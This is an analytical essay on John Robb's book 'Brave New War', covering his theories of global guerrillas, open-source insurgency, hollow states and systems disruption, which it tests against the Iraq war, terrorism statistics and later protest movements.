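# John Robb's "Brave New War" (2007): its theory of conflict and its use in his writing on AI

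## The book and its claim about small groups and weakened states

*Brave New War: The Next Stage of Terrorism and the End of Globalization* is a 2007 book by John Robb, an American military analyst and former software executive, about the future of armed conflict. Robb argues that cheap technology and global networks let small groups fight states, and that these groups will do so mostly by breaking the things modern economies depend on, such as pipelines and power grids. He calls them global guerrillas, which was also the name of the blog where he had been developing the theory since 2004.

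Robb's career explains why he saw an insurgency as something like an open-source software project, in which strangers improve a shared product without a boss. He trained as an astronautical engineer at the US Air Force Academy, became a pilot, and planned and commanded counterterrorism missions with US Special Operations Command before leaving the Air Force in 1992. He then worked as an analyst at Forrester Research, a technology research firm, and co-founded a company that used servers in 54 cities to check every five minutes whether banks' and brokers' online systems were working. From 2001 he ran UserLand Software, an early maker of blogging tools.

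Robb was looking at the insurgency in Iraq. The US-led coalition had beaten Saddam Hussein's army quickly in 2003 but then could not suppress dozens of separate armed groups. *Money for old rope?* (Maria, 2010), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, quotes with some distaste Robb's account that the US military was "getting trounced" and had no idea why. He set out to explain the failure and thought his explanation would apply well beyond Iraq. Zenpundit's *Brave New War*, a review by a military-affairs blogger, quotes his description of the war as "the modern equivalent of the Spanish Civil War", the conflict in which Europe's powers tried out the methods of the next war.

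Robb started from fourth-generation warfare, a theory that the conservative military writer William Lind and several co-authors developed in the United States. It divides modern war into generations. In the first three, state armies fight each other, and the emphasis moves from massed troops to centrally directed firepower and then to manoeuvre. In the fourth, states lose their monopoly on war, and weak non-state forces can beat stronger opponents by wearing down their will and legitimacy. Robb accepts most of this. In passages that Daily Kos' *John Robb tracks Global Guerrillas* quotes with page numbers, he calls guerrilla wars "primarily moral conflicts" because the armies seldom meet in a decisive battle, so the side that better withstands casualties and disruption wins.

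Robb differs from older accounts of guerrilla war on who the guerrillas work for and what they want. Cold War guerrillas often served as proxies for states. Al-Qaeda had its own money and training, and in the early 1990s it financed development projects in Sudan, so the money flowed from the non-state group to the state. Robb thinks al-Qaeda wants Iraq and Saudi Arabia to collapse, not to govern them, so that it can exercise power through feudal relationships in the vacuum. Joyner's *Guerrilla War and Failed States* reports that Robb generalised the point on his blog, writing that nearly every guerrilla group worth watching was pursuing "state failure rather than state replacement". Much of the theory depends on this claim, because a group that only has to stop a government from working needs far fewer people than one that has to run a country.

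The book has nine chapters in three parts. The first part, "The Future of War Is Now", covers the rise of the small group and its new strategic weapon. The second, "Global Guerrillas", describes how the groups organise and what they attack, and the third, "How Globalization Will Put an End to Globalization", covers consequences and defence. In the preface, quoted by the blogger a517dogg (2007), Robb asks readers to treat the book "as a buffet table and not a five-course meal", which is good advice because the parts have held up very unevenly.

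### From cheap technology to the end of globalization

Robb considers small, superempowered groups, rather than any rival state, the main threat to the Western way of life. He defines such a group as one "riding on the leverage provided by rapid technology improvement and global integration". One example in the Daily Kos excerpts is Sony's PlayStation 2, a game console with enough graphics power to guide a missile. Glenn Reynolds, who had just published a cheerful book about technology empowering ordinary people, writes in his City Journal review, also titled *Brave New War*, that an AK-47 probably makes its owner the equal of a hundred Roman soldiers.

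Modern economies rely on interdependent networks, so a cheap attack on the right pipeline or substation can cause losses far larger than its cost. Robb calls this systems disruption. The concept adds to the familiar observation that explosives have improved, since better weapons alone would not get a small group very far against a state. Robb uses it to argue that guerrillas can fight states strategically without weapons of mass destruction.

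States are poorly placed to respond because of globalization. Interdependence constrains their decisions, they can put only limited resources into war, and taxes are harder to raise when companies can move abroad. When a state fails to provide security or electricity, people turn to what Robb calls primary loyalties, meaning their attachments to family, clan, tribe, gang, religion or ethnic group. In passages that readers collected in Goodreads' *Brave New War Quotes*, he says the clan or gang supplies aid and safety that "the state cannot or will not deliver" and gets loyalty in return. In Iraq this became a cycle in which attacks on infrastructure left the interim government unable to deliver basic services, the government lost legitimacy as a result, and armed groups filled the gap.

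This leads Robb to the claim in his subtitle, "the end of globalization". He argues that the technology and open markets that built the global economy also equip the people attacking it. Governments may then do as much harm as the attackers if they give up economic integration to protect themselves. He suggests that the United States could end up like the Soviet Union in the 1980s, driven to bankruptcy by an opponent it could not compete with economically.

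This last step is weak, as Robb's own defence of it shows. In an interview with Robb published in June 2007 (Joyner, *New War and the Threat to Globalization*), James Joyner, a former US Army officer who also reviewed the book, pointed out that American defence spending was historically low as a share of the economy and asked how bankruptcy was supposed to happen. Robb answered mostly by citing the cost of entitlement programmes, government debt and tax competition between states, which may be serious problems but were not caused by guerrillas. He added that systems disruption could single out one country and make it less competitive, which does belong to the theory, but he did not estimate how large the effect would be.

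The book's most quoted forecast takes the first step to its extreme. Several summaries paraphrase it, and *Open-source warfare*, Henley's review for the libertarian magazine Reason, quotes it. Robb writes that the threshold for small groups to conduct warfare has already fallen, and that over time, "perhaps in as little as 20 years", the process will end in "the ability of one man to declare war on the world and win". Robb hedges the date, and the twenty years are not quite up, so timing alone doesn't prove the forecast false.

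Robb gives little space to weapons of mass destruction. He argues that chemical and biological arms are not massively destructive and that nuclear weapons are much harder for small groups to get and use than most assessments suggest. His forecast therefore depends entirely on systems disruption, and it is hard to see how one person blacking out power grids could ever defeat the world, rather than cost it a great deal of money. Reynolds finds the forecast plausible partly because he has biotechnology and nanotechnology in mind, but someone who shares Robb's low opinion of biological weapons cannot rely on that reasoning.

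### The hollow state

Robb uses the term "hollow state" for a state that still exists formally but is losing control. The term probably comes from his blog rather than the book. Zenpundit's list of eighteen key concepts from the book includes primary loyalties and superempowered groups but not the hollow state, and the term appears in none of the chapter titles. Robb was certainly using the image by June 2007, when he told Joyner that nobody could remake states "being hollowed out" by global guerrillas, but the definitions in circulation are later.

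Global Dashboard's *What does a Hollow State look like?* (2008) quotes a definition from December 2008. It describes a hollow state as having the trappings of a modern nation-state without its legitimacy, services or control. Real power belongs to corporations and to criminal or guerrilla groups, which compete for sectors of the economy. Ordinary life goes on in a debased form. Global Dashboard gave Robert Mugabe's Zimbabwe as an example, where soldiers were looting food and there was no functioning health service.

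Robb's blog post of March 2009, reproduced in P2P Foundation's *Hollow State*, distinguishes a hollow state from a failed one. In a failed state such as Somalia, most arms of government have dissolved, and security, law, health care and schooling have broken down completely. A hollow state keeps its international presence and its army. It still provides services to a much smaller group of people, usually around the capital, and parts of the country look normal. It has given up large areas to armed networks, openly in Lebanon and tacitly in Mexico. Robb was answering analysts who said Mexico was in no danger of becoming a failed state. He agreed, but thought they were looking for the wrong condition.

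That distinction is useful, and it fits the book's account of guerrillas who would rather keep a government weak than replace it. But Robb never says how much territory or legitimacy a state must lose to qualify. By November 2011 he was applying the idea to the United States, and he had redefined such a state as a shell through which global financial interests loot what remains of the economy, with no mention of guerrillas. A category that covers both Mexico's lost provinces and American financial policy does not distinguish between states very well, and Robb changed it again in 2026.

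### What the reviewers argued about

The book got more attention than most works of military theory. David Brooks devoted a New York Times column to it in May 2007 and called it "a fast, thought-sparking book". Noah Shachtman, who edited Wired's military blog, wrote that for years nobody had understood America's enemies better than Robb. Small Wars Journal's *Global Guerrillas* (2007) praised a "rather brilliant synthesis" of fourth-generation warfare with existing ideas about networks and swarming. That description attributes much of the book's originality to its combination of these ideas.

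Brooks warned that if the insurgents beat the United States in Iraq, every other enemy would study their techniques. Joyner objected in Outside the Beltway's *Insurgent Advantage* that Robb himself thought the war unwinnable and expected the techniques to spread whatever happened in Iraq.

The most substantial criticism concerned how much damage small groups can do. Lind (2007), who helped to found the school Robb was building on, welcomed most of the book in a review for the news agency UPI and thought Robb "wholly correct" about insurgents who share methods without a central command. But he suspected that Robb's Air Force background had misled him about critical targets. Air forces have long believed that destroying the right nodes wins wars, as when American bombers attacked German ball-bearing plants, but this seldom works because the enemy reroutes, repairs and falls back on spare capacity.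 Reynolds independently made the same objection, while granting that tight budgets and just-in-time supply chains had made civilian systems more fragile. Joyner added that societies adjust to disruption, so guerrillas have to keep escalating to have any effect, but he still gave guerrillas the advantage because breaking things is easier than building them.

Henley disagreed with Robb about what counts as success. In a passage that Futurismic quotes, he argues that a group succeeds in a strategic war when it attains its strategic goals. If global guerrillas "really just want failed states", then Robb is right, because the world has plenty. But if they want what guerrillas have usually wanted, such as regional autonomy, their ability to wreck a pipeline is little evidence that they are succeeding. Robb partly answered this in the Joyner interview. He said that most groups challenging states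 were gaining autonomy and wealth, but that groups fighting in the same loose insurgency tend to cancel out each other's political aims, and "nobody fully gets what they want". This concedes a good deal to Henley, because a group can benefit from a war without winning it.

Joyner's (2007) review for the Washington Examiner, also titled *Brave New War*, summarised the book's message as being that the terrorists "are not only winning, they are unstoppable." Parts of the book lend themselves to this fatalistic reading. Robb writes that "any small group can successfully wage war" and that almost any cause can now raise an army. He also doubts that the nation-state can even conceive of a useful role for itself against the new threat.

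"Unstoppable" overstates Robb's position, though. He thinks governments cannot prevent every attack or eliminate terrorism, but that particular terrorists can fail and some measures help. He told Joyner that al-Qaeda had suffered serious blows in Afghanistan, and that "good old fashioned police work" and special operations do fine against classic symbolic terrorism, meaning attacks staged for shock. In the foreword to *Brave New War* (Robb, 2007), the journalist James Fallows reports him saying that a big, coordinated, non-nuclear attack was no longer realistic for al-Qaeda, because it takes too many skilled people and too much time. Robb's answer to disruption, which Joyner reports at the end of his own review, is to build systems that recover quickly. The editor's note to the interview describes his position better by comparing terrorists to computer viruses, which people take precautions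 against but never get rid of.

### Attack data since 2007

The best long-run figures on terrorism come from the Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026* (2026), which uses a database of every terrorist incident reported in open sources since January 2007, the year the book came out. Deaths rose to a peak of 10,882 in 2015 and fell to 5,582 in 2025, the lowest figure in the series. The number of countries with at least one death fell from 57 to 36 between those years. A reader of the book in 2007 who expected Iraq's violence to spread everywhere would have been wrong. In Iraq, deaths from terrorism have fallen by 99 per cent.

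Small groups are not responsible for most of the killing. Four organisations accounted for 3,869 of the deaths in 2025: Islamic State with its affiliates, the Sahel jihadist coalition JNIM, the Pakistani Taliban and Somalia's al-Shabaab. All twenty of the year's deadliest attacks were claimed by, or probably carried out by, JNIM, Islamic State and its branches, al-Shabaab or Boko Haram. Nine of the twenty hit military camps, posts or patrols. Most of the others were massacres in villages and places of worship, some of them with machetes. None was mainly an attack on a pipeline or a power grid. Hamas governed territory when it led the worst attack of recent years, the 2023 assault on Israel that killed over 1,100 people.

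Lone attackers carried out 93 per cent of fatal attacks in the West over the past five years, and they were three times as likely as groups of two or more to succeed in carrying out an attack. Their success rate probably reflects the difficulty of catching a person with no accomplices beforehand, more than superempowerment. A man with a truck killed 14 people in New Orleans in January 2025, and two gunmen killed 15 at Bondi Beach that December. All Western countries together recorded 57 deaths from attacks that year. There is no sign in these figures that one person's destructive power is approaching a state's.

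Some of what Robb described has happened. Colombian guerrillas copied drone tactics from the war in Ukraine, and the institute counts 77 drone attacks there across 2024 and 2025. In Burkina Faso, attacks on soldiers and police killed 419 people in 40 incidents in 2024 and 643 in 34 incidents in 2025, so the average number of deaths per attack almost doubled. There is also good evidence for the link to weak states. About 64 per cent of attacks take place within 100 kilometres of an international border, often in areas where government control is weakest. In sub-Saharan Africa, 71 per cent of recruits to extremist groups named abuses by state security forces as their tipping point, which is close to Robb's account of people withdrawing their loyalty from a state that does not protect them. The Sahel had under one per cent of the world's terrorism deaths in 2007 and has more than half now.

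His claim that wars between states were "for all intents and purposes, obsolete" has held up much worse. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. In February 2026 Pakistan declared a state of war and bombed Kabul and Kandahar, and the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Robb had allowed for rare exceptions, which he expected to create vacuums where non-state groups would thrive. The institute fears such a vacuum along the Afghan–Pakistani border.

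Death counts can test only part of Robb's theory, because he expected the important damage to be economic. They can also mislead. Terrorism deaths in Afghanistan have fallen by 95 per cent since 2007, but the Taliban took the country back in 2021, and an insurgency that wins needs terrorism less. Terrorism deaths have also fallen in the central Sahel, at least partly for a similar reason. JNIM has turned to attacking supply chains and blockading major cities, a strategy much like those in Robb's book. It is also killing fewer civilians, and the institute thinks the jihadists want to win over the population and consolidate the territory they have taken. Guerrillas behave this way when they intend to govern, as the Taliban did, but Robb thought guerrillas had given up that ambition.

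## How an insurgency works without a central command

Guerrillas who don't want to govern have less to agree on, but they still have to fight the same enemy at the same time. In Iraq the armed groups were small and often hostile to one another. In a September 2004 blog post, "The Bazaar's Open Source Platform", Robb asked how "small, potentially antagonistic networks combine to conduct war" (quoted in Crawford, 2006, *Iraqi Insurgency, Open Source, and the Bazaar*).

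Robb thought the Iraqi insurgency worked like open-source software, and he described it as a bazaar, a term from the programmer Eric Raymond's essay "The Cathedral and the Bazaar". Raymond compared conventional software to a cathedral, which a few people build in seclusion to a plan. He compared projects like the Linux operating system to a bazaar, where crowds of volunteers release unfinished versions and fix each other's mistakes.

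Robb adapts Raymond's lessons for programmers to guerrillas, almost line by line. In his version, a group should try new attacks early and often, without waiting for a perfect plan. If enough groups are trying, one of them will eventually find a way to disrupt a difficult target, and the rest only have to copy it. Other groups are a guerrilla's most valuable allies, because they improve on his plans and their activity helps to hide him. Simple attacks are best because more groups can adopt them.

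### From the first attack to a swarm

The process starts when one group shows that the enemy can be hurt. Robb compares a spectacular attack to an alpha release, the rough first version of a program. According to the review *Reading :: Brave New War* (2009), he expects other groups to copy the attack's basic design, alter it and carry out their own versions.

The attack also makes a promise believable. Raymond wrote that a new software project needs a "plausible promise", meaning that the first version can be crude as long as volunteers can see it becoming something good. Robb uses the phrase for a goal simple enough to unite groups that agree on little else. In Iraq the goal was to drive out the occupying forces. Baathists (members of Saddam Hussein's old ruling party), al-Qaeda and criminal gangs could all fight for that, and each had its own reasons for wanting a weak state afterwards.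 *Open Source Bazaar Model of Terrorism*, a blog post from October 2004, quotes Robb's view that the war differed from earlier insurgencies in having no "center of gravity as we commonly understand it", such as a party or a campaign for ethnic independence.

The insurgency had far too many groups for one headquarters to direct, though nobody had a firm count. David Brooks's column on the book, excerpted in *David Brooks Writes of "Brave New War" and the Open Source Insurgency*, gives between 70 and 100. The 2009 review cites a page on which Robb describes the insurgency growing to hundreds of groups, from single families to organisations with thousands of members.

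The groups then copy each other's tactics. In *John Robb on War, Peace, and Resilient Communities*, an online discussion hosted by Lebkowsky (2011), Robb called tactics the source code in this kind of war and said that groups share them through demonstration, media coverage and direct contact. His example was the roadside bomb recipes that groups in Iraq passed to each other. *"Open Source" Insurgents Rise* (2005), a Military.com article, reports a cross-border case from John Arquilla of the Naval Postgraduate School, in which would-be insurgents in the Sahara asked online how best to build bombs and got answers from Iraq.

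Robb calls the resulting coordination stigmergy, a term biologists use for the way ants and termites organise their work by responding to traces that other insects have left. Similarly, a guerrilla group that sees a certain kind of convoy burning on television learns what to attack and how, without needing an order that the enemy could intercept.

Such a movement has leaders, but they lead only by example. A group that finds a new bomb design or a weakly defended target gains attention and imitators. If its leaders then try to take control of the movement or change its goal, the other groups ignore them and may attack them. Robb thinks killing a leader achieves little, because other groups already know the leader's methods and don't wait for instructions.

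### Robb's advice in 2005

Robb brought the argument to a large audience in an October 2005 New York Times op-ed, *The Open-Source War* (Robb, 2005). He cited US military figures that put the insurgency at an estimated 12,000 to 20,000 people, with 1,000 to 3,000 killed or captured each month. At that rate, the military would already have destroyed the insurgency several times over, yet attacks were still increasing.

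Robb offered two explanations. The insurgency might be much larger than the Pentagon thought, since some observers believed that up to a fifth of two million former Baathists were involved. Or it might be a network of small autonomous groups that recombined after losses, which would make it "virtually immune to attrition and decapitation". He built his argument on the second explanation, but the first would account for the same figures without any theory of networks, because a large, angry population that keeps supplying recruits can also sustain a hierarchical army.

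In the op-ed, Robb then went through the Americans' options. They could not out-innovate the insurgents, because their bureaucracy was too slow and had not even delivered enough body armour. They could not split the insurgents, because there were "few visible fault lines" and the groups seldom fought each other. They could withdraw and let the insurgents win, since a movement like this often falls apart once it has what it wanted. But Robb thought it was too late, as the insurgents' goal was already shifting from American withdrawal to the collapse of the Iraqi government.

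That left what he called IBM's approach, after the company that had embraced open-source software rather than fight it. The United States would give up the state's monopoly on violence and use Shiite and Kurdish militias against the mainly Sunni insurgents. He cited El Salvador in the 1980s and Colombia in the 1990s as places where militias had worked. He wrote that the militias would produce enough "controlled chaos" for the administration to claim victory and leave, but that they would "exact a horrible toll on Iraq" and might last for decades.

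### The Sunni Awakening

A movement without a command can't easily negotiate, because nobody can sign an agreement that binds the rest. It can't govern either, for much the same reason. Robb accepted that it would probably dissolve once it achieved its promise. He paid less attention to the possibility of its members getting a better offer first, as happened in Iraq within a year or so of the op-ed.

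In autumn 2006 Sheikh Sattar Albu Risha, a tribal leader in Anbar province, agreed to help American forces fight al-Qaeda in Iraq in exchange for protection. Other Sunni groups followed, many of them former insurgents, and became known as the Sons of Iraq. By the end of 2007 they had 100,000 members. In a policy brief for Harvard's Belfer Center, Stephen Biddle, Jeffrey Friedman and Jacob Shapiro conclude that most of the Sunni insurgency changed sides.

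In *Testing the Surge* (2012), Biddle, Friedman and Shapiro tried to separate the effect of the Awakening from that of the "surge", the 2007 reinforcement of about 30,000 American troops under a new doctrine of living among civilians and protecting them. They used 193,264 military incident reports from 2004 to 2008 and interviewed 70 coalition officers. For 38 areas, they knew when the Sons of Iraq first appeared, so they compared the trend in violence during the three months before that date with the trend during the three months after.

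Violence fell faster afterwards in 24 of the 38. The average monthly decline rose from 2.5 percent of the local peak to 5.8 percent. The officers' interviews suggest this happened because men who had fought beside al-Qaeda knew its members, safe houses and bomb workshops, so the Americans could now find people who had depended on secrecy. Biddle and colleagues estimate that without the Sons of Iraq, the same reduction could have taken more than three years of fighting at surge strength.

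A before-and-after comparison can't fully establish the cause. Minkov and Tikuisis read the incident data differently in *Revisiting the 2007 Surge in Iraq*, finding that violence had generally peaked before the surge and suggesting that several other trends contributed. But the objection to Robb doesn't depend on how much violence the Awakening prevented. He had written that the insurgency had few fault lines to exploit, and most of its Sunni fighters then went over to the Americans.

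Biddle and colleagues describe four earlier attempts by Sunni groups to break with al-Qaeda, two of which had already failed by the time of Robb's op-ed. The Albu Nimr tribe allied with American forces in 2004, but the only help it got was a single detachment of a dozen special forces soldiers, and al-Qaeda's counterattacks ended the alliance. The Hamza Brigade, an armed movement, turned on al-Qaeda in the spring of 2005 and had dissolved by September. Fear explains at least part of the low level of infighting, which Robb took as a sign of shared purpose.

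The fourth attempt also fits poorly with his view of leaders. Seventeen tribal elders formed the Anbar People's Council in late 2005, which had wide popular support and included many former insurgents. Al-Qaeda killed almost half of the elders by the end of January 2006, and the council disbanded. But when a bomb killed Sheikh Sattar in 2007, his movement survived. Biddle and colleagues attribute the difference to the surge, which could protect the people who remained. On the Shiite side, the cleric Muqtada al-Sadr took the largest militia out of the fighting by announcing a ceasefire in August 2007, so one man's order could still matter a great deal in a war with dozens of factions.

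Robb used the theory to explain the Awakening in 2011, when he told Lebkowsky that an open-source movement treats anyone who tries to control it as damage, and that the other groups in Iraq had destroyed al-Qaeda for this reason. This is partly right, since al-Qaeda's criminal activities and its seizure of smuggling income had turned former allies against it. But the other groups had already tried to get rid of it with little or no outside help, and had lost. They succeeded when a large conventional army supported them.

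Robb's advice held up better than his diagnosis. Irregular local forces did prove essential, but the ones that made the difference were Sunni former insurgents, and he had recommended their Shiite and Kurdish enemies. By October 2007, according to Linuxlookup's *Open sourcing the US military*, he was arguing for funding and partnering with many guerrilla groups. The Americans were by then doing roughly that, and they eventually signed more than 200 separate contracts with the Sons of Iraq. This fits Robb's picture of a movement that nobody can negotiate with as a whole, though the United States was able to pay groups within it separately to cooperate.

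### Do casualty statistics support the theory?

Robb also told Lebkowsky that his work on open-source warfare had ended up in a study on the cover of Nature. The study, published in 2009 by a team that included the physicist Neil Johnson, is the main quantitative evidence people cite for the idea, but its subject is narrower than Robb implied.

The team found close similarities in the size and timing of violent events across several insurgencies. Event sizes had no typical value and approximately followed a power law, in which the probability of an event with x casualties is proportional to x raised to the power −α. For modern insurgencies, α is near 2.5, so an attack that kills 20 people is five to six times rarer than one that kills 10. The same ratio holds between attacks that kill 100 and 50.

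To explain the pattern, the team modelled an insurgent population as groups that keep merging and breaking up. *Explaining conflict violence in terms of conflict actor dynamics* (Tkacova, Idler, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) describes a version with two sides. The model picks two fighters at random. If they are on the same side, their groups merge. If they are enemies, their groups fight, both take losses, and the smaller one breaks into fragments. Repeating this many times produces a power law with an exponent of 2.5. Large battles are rarer when the two sides are more unequal in strength.

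This supports the general picture of insurgents as a shifting population of groups. The Nature paper cites Robb's book, alongside two other works, as one of several hypotheses consistent with its model. But the model includes neither a plausible promise nor the copying of tactics. Its groups grow by merging, whereas Robb's stay separate and learn from each other. An insurgency could fit the curve even if no group had imitated another.

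Colombia's largest rebel army, the FARC, had regional blocs and a leadership that signed a peace agreement in 2016, and it demobilised the following year. This structure was very different from a bazaar, which makes Colombia a good check on the model. Tkacova and colleagues analysed 3,303 deadly events there between 1989 and 2018, with the FARC and the state accounting for over three quarters of the interactions. The power-law exponent for the whole country was 2.54, almost exactly what the model gives for insurgencies in general. Across seven regions it ranged from 2.00 to 3.18, and three of the seven failed the study's test for a power law over the full period. They interpret the variation as a measure of how evenly matched the local forces were. We therefore can't tell from an exponent near 2.5 whether an insurgency has a central command.

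### An old idea, or a useful description

Military readers argued about the concept more directly. Frank Hoffman, a retired Marine, reviewed the book for Small Wars Journal in 2007. He compared the guerrillas' exchange of methods to Wikipedia, suggested the name "Wikiwar", and recommended the book "without reservation" to students of irregular warfare. A long dispute broke out in the comments under his review in January 2011, just after Tunisia's president was overthrown.

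A commenter called Dayuhan thought the term "open-source warfare" was "too generic to be of any great use". Dayuhan argued that people had applied it to conflicts with very little in common, and that the particular causes and interests in each conflict were what mattered. Dayuhan added that crowds had overthrown rulers in Manila in 1986 and Paris in 1789 without a theory of open-source warfare. Another commenter, Bob's World, said that a carpenter with power tools is still a carpenter. An anonymous defender answered that the tools had changed the event, since Tunisian protesters had used Google Earth to show each other where the security forces were. He also asked why the intelligence agencies had missed it if all this was so familiar.

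Bill M., a self-described fan of the model, had the most sensible position. He found it "a useful way to describe the situation, nothing more". Iraq mostly supports his view. The model describes well how bomb designs spread and why there was nobody to sign a surrender. It was a poor guide to which groups would defect and what would persuade them. To learn that, the Americans needed the local knowledge Dayuhan was asking for. The objection that the idea is old matters less, because although insurgents have always copied each other, a group in the Sahara could not previously have asked one in Iraq for help and received an answer during the war.

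### From insurgency to protest

In *OPEN SOURCE INSURGENCY >> How to start* (2009), a repost from his blog, Robb claims that the same method of organisation also suits non-violent struggles. The uprisings of 2011 seemed to him to confirm this. In Egypt the plausible promise was the removal of Hosni Mubarak, and groups with little else in common joined and improvised until he fell. Johnson, working from statistics, makes a similar connection in *Escalation, timing and severity of insurgent and terrorist events* (2011), arguing that the borders between insurgency, crime, cyberwar and events like the Arab Spring and that summer's London riots were blurring.

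Robb expected most of the Arab uprisings to succeed, and by his narrow standard of removing the ruler, those in Tunisia, Egypt and Libya did so within the year. The aftermath fits a weakness in his model, which is that a crowd that has agreed only on removing one man has no programme once he is gone. In Egypt the army was back in power by 2013. In Bahrain the government crushed the protests, and in Syria the ruler held on through more than a decade of civil war. A shared goal and many imitators were evidently not enough against a government willing to kill on a large scale.

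Robb later described Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign as an open-source insurgency too, but it fits his theory less closely. A candidate led the campaign and took office when it won, whereas under Robb's theory leaders should lose their followers once they try to take charge.

In *Igniting Minneapolis*, written in February, Robb (2026) applies the theory to the campaign against raids in the city by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US deportation agency. He thought the campaign had failed. He starts from the idea of a vanguard (*foco* in Che Guevara's version), a small, dedicated group that takes bold action, provokes the government into overreacting, and uses the overreaction to win supporters. This is close to the early group in his older theory, with more emphasis on provocation.

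In Robb's reading, the Minneapolis activists did all of this. They ran discussion groups, wrote a training manual, and built a system in which residents reported ICE vehicles by smartphone and a database alerted nearby activists. Confrontations grew more aggressive until agents shot two people, Renee Good and Alex Pretti, on camera. Two former presidents publicly supported the protests. But he thinks nothing followed on the scale of the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests, which had spread from Minneapolis to nearly every American city. He writes that the 2020 protests had largely passive or supportive police, vocal political backing and generous corporate donations.

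People in the city dispute Robb's description of what the activists were doing. When Fortune (2026) asked Jason Chavez, a city council member, about a clash with agents, he said he "didn't see anybody 'confronting'" and had seen people warning their neighbours that ICE was there. If the aim was to warn neighbours, the activists' success shouldn't be judged by whether their movement spread nationwide. If Robb is right about the aim, the case is a problem for his theory, because by his own account there was bold action, an overreaction and public outrage, but no wider movement followed.

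## Attacks on networks, and the book's remedy

Guerrillas have far less money than the states they fight, however quickly they learn from each other. Robb thinks systems disruption compensates for this, and he presents it as an investment. The return on an attack is the economic damage it causes divided by its cost.

The political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon had already argued in *The Rise of Complex Terrorism* (2002) that rich countries magnify terrorists' power by relying on intricate networks and packing vital assets into small areas. Robb adds a reason why guerrillas would come to prefer such targets. He told Joyner that symbolic terrorism has diminishing returns, because each attack must outdo the last to have the same effect, and al-Qaeda could hardly outdo 11 September. An attack that cuts off a country's oil income doesn't depend on shock for its effect.

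### The $2,000 pipeline attack

Robb's main example is an attack on oil pipelines in southern Iraq in the summer of 2004. He estimates that it cost the attackers about $2,000 and cost Iraq about $500 million in lost exports, roughly 250,000 times as much.

He probably means the bombing of that June, and if so, the damage figure is about right. In PBS NewsHour's *Attacks Cripple Iraqi Oil Exports; Security Official Killed* (2004), an official of the southern oil company said that exports through Basra had stopped, that repairs would take at least a week, and that Iraq was losing $60 million a day. That comes to $420 million over a week. But the bombers had hit two pipelines of different sizes, and an industry source told the Mail & Guardian that repairing the smaller one would restore about 700,000 of the usual 1.6 million barrels a day, which would have cut the daily loss by nearly half.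 The $2,000 figure is harder to check, and presumably covers materials more than the time or risk of the people involved.

A more serious problem is that Robb chose an exceptionally successful attack. The Jamestown Foundation's *The Threat To Iraqi Oil* puts losses from 130 pipeline attacks over seven months at $200 million, or about $1.5 million each. If each attack also cost $2,000, the average return was about 770 times the cost. That is still a large return, but it is less than a three-hundredth of Robb's figure. Resilience, a website on energy and sustainability, quotes Robb giving a different figure, a return of 100,000 times on small attacks.

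A fairer formula would multiply the damage from a successful attack by the chance of success before dividing by the cost. Even that would leave out the losses that failed attacks can cause the defender. In April 2004 the US Navy intercepted boats carrying explosives to Iraq's Gulf oil terminals. Iraq's oil minister still put the lost exports at $28 million, and Brookings puts the cost of what seems to be the same attack at $40 million. Brookings also reports that the occupation authorities employed about 14,000 guards for the oil system. Robb's ratio leaves out their wages, so in this respect it understates the damage.

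By November 2005, attacks were keeping about 500,000 barrels a day off the market, at a cost of at least $28 million a day, according to the Sun Journal (2005). AsiaNews (2005) put Iraq's total losses from sabotage at $11 billion by that July. However, the oil price implied by these reports had risen from about $37 a barrel in June 2004 to $56, so Iraq earned more per barrel exported. Iraq could also still sell any oil left in the ground later, but that would do little to help the government pay its police now.

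An attack can bring a high return without endangering the state. At $60 million a day, Iraq's southern exports were worth about $22 billion a year, and a week without them cost about 2 per cent of that. To threaten the government, the guerrillas had to keep attacking.

### How one failure spreads

Robb calls the ideal target the systempunkt, a term adapted from the German *Schwerpunkt*, the point where a commander concentrates his effort. In a passage that Lind quotes, Robb defines it as a point that "will collapse the target system if it is destroyed". In infrastructure, collapse means flows stop and people lose money or run short of supplies. In a market, it means traders lose confidence.

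In an electricity grid, a local failure can become a large one. When a line fails, its power moves to other lines. If those are already close to their limits, they overload and shut down too, and the load shifts to the lines still working. The blackout of August 2003 in the American Northeast was a cascading failure of this kind, and it happened without an attacker. Reynolds, in his City Journal review, says it left 40 million Americans without power for hours or days. He adds that telecommunications had a similar weakness because companies had cut costs by routing most traffic through a few hubs.

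Robb also stretches the idea to societies. He told Joyner that the 2006 bombing of the Golden Mosque in Samarra, a Shiite shrine, disrupted a social system. The bombing did set off a wave of sectarian killing, but nobody has a model of Iraqi society comparable to those electrical engineers use to predict how a grid will fail. If we can recognise a social systempunkt only after the violence has spread, the term doesn't explain why it spread.

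Robb expects guerrillas to aim for partial disruption rather than total collapse. Frank Hoffman explains in his review for Small Wars Journal that they try to keep the damage below the level that would bring an overwhelming response. Partial disruption drains the economy and makes the government look useless, without giving it an occasion to rally the country. Residents will probably blame the attackers for a month-long blackout, but if the power fails every few days, they may start to blame the electricity ministry.

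Critics doubted that attacks on networks would bring governments down. In Zenpundit's *Global Guerillas Debated*, the blogger Dan of tdaxp argues that when a public does turn against a corrupt government after such attacks, the real cause is paralysis that existed beforehand. Robb can reply that his guerrillas want to weaken the state rather than replace it. But Dan's objection still suggests that disruption works mainly on states that are already hollow. Lind adds that people at war tolerate hardships they would not accept in peacetime.

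### Local systems in place of central protection

Robb would rather limit the damage from attacks than have governments try to guard every kilometre of pipe, which none can do. He calls his approach "dynamic decentralized resilience". Towns and households would produce more of their own power and food while staying connected to the wider networks, and local police would take on more security work. A review on the blog Automatic Ballpoint describes everyone both drawing from the grid and contributing to it, for example with solar panels. The state would offer incentives and build common platforms, leaving companies and communities to work out the details.

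The best argument for this remedy is that it would help even if Robb were wrong about guerrillas. He told Joyner that pandemics and global warming would cause similar shocks, and backup power is useful to a town in a blackout whatever the cause.

Reynolds notes, however, that switching to wind and solar power might at that point have caused more disruption than terrorists could. He also thought the book gave too little advice to readers who accepted its message and wanted to know where to start. When Joyner made a similar complaint, Robb answered that he could offer "a philosophy of approach" but wasn't going to tell everybody in the world what to do.

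Robb acknowledges that some people would be left out. He predicts that middle-class families will form "armored suburbs" with their own generators and civilian police auxiliaries. *Power to the People* (2011), a blog post, quotes him as expecting that people who can't afford this will have to "make do with the remains of the national system", in cities with constant surveillance and few services. He hopes that later innovation will improve things for them. But by his own theory, people whom the state has stopped serving turn to gangs and clans for protection. A remedy that lets the better-off stop relying on public services could therefore produce more of the hollow states he worried about.

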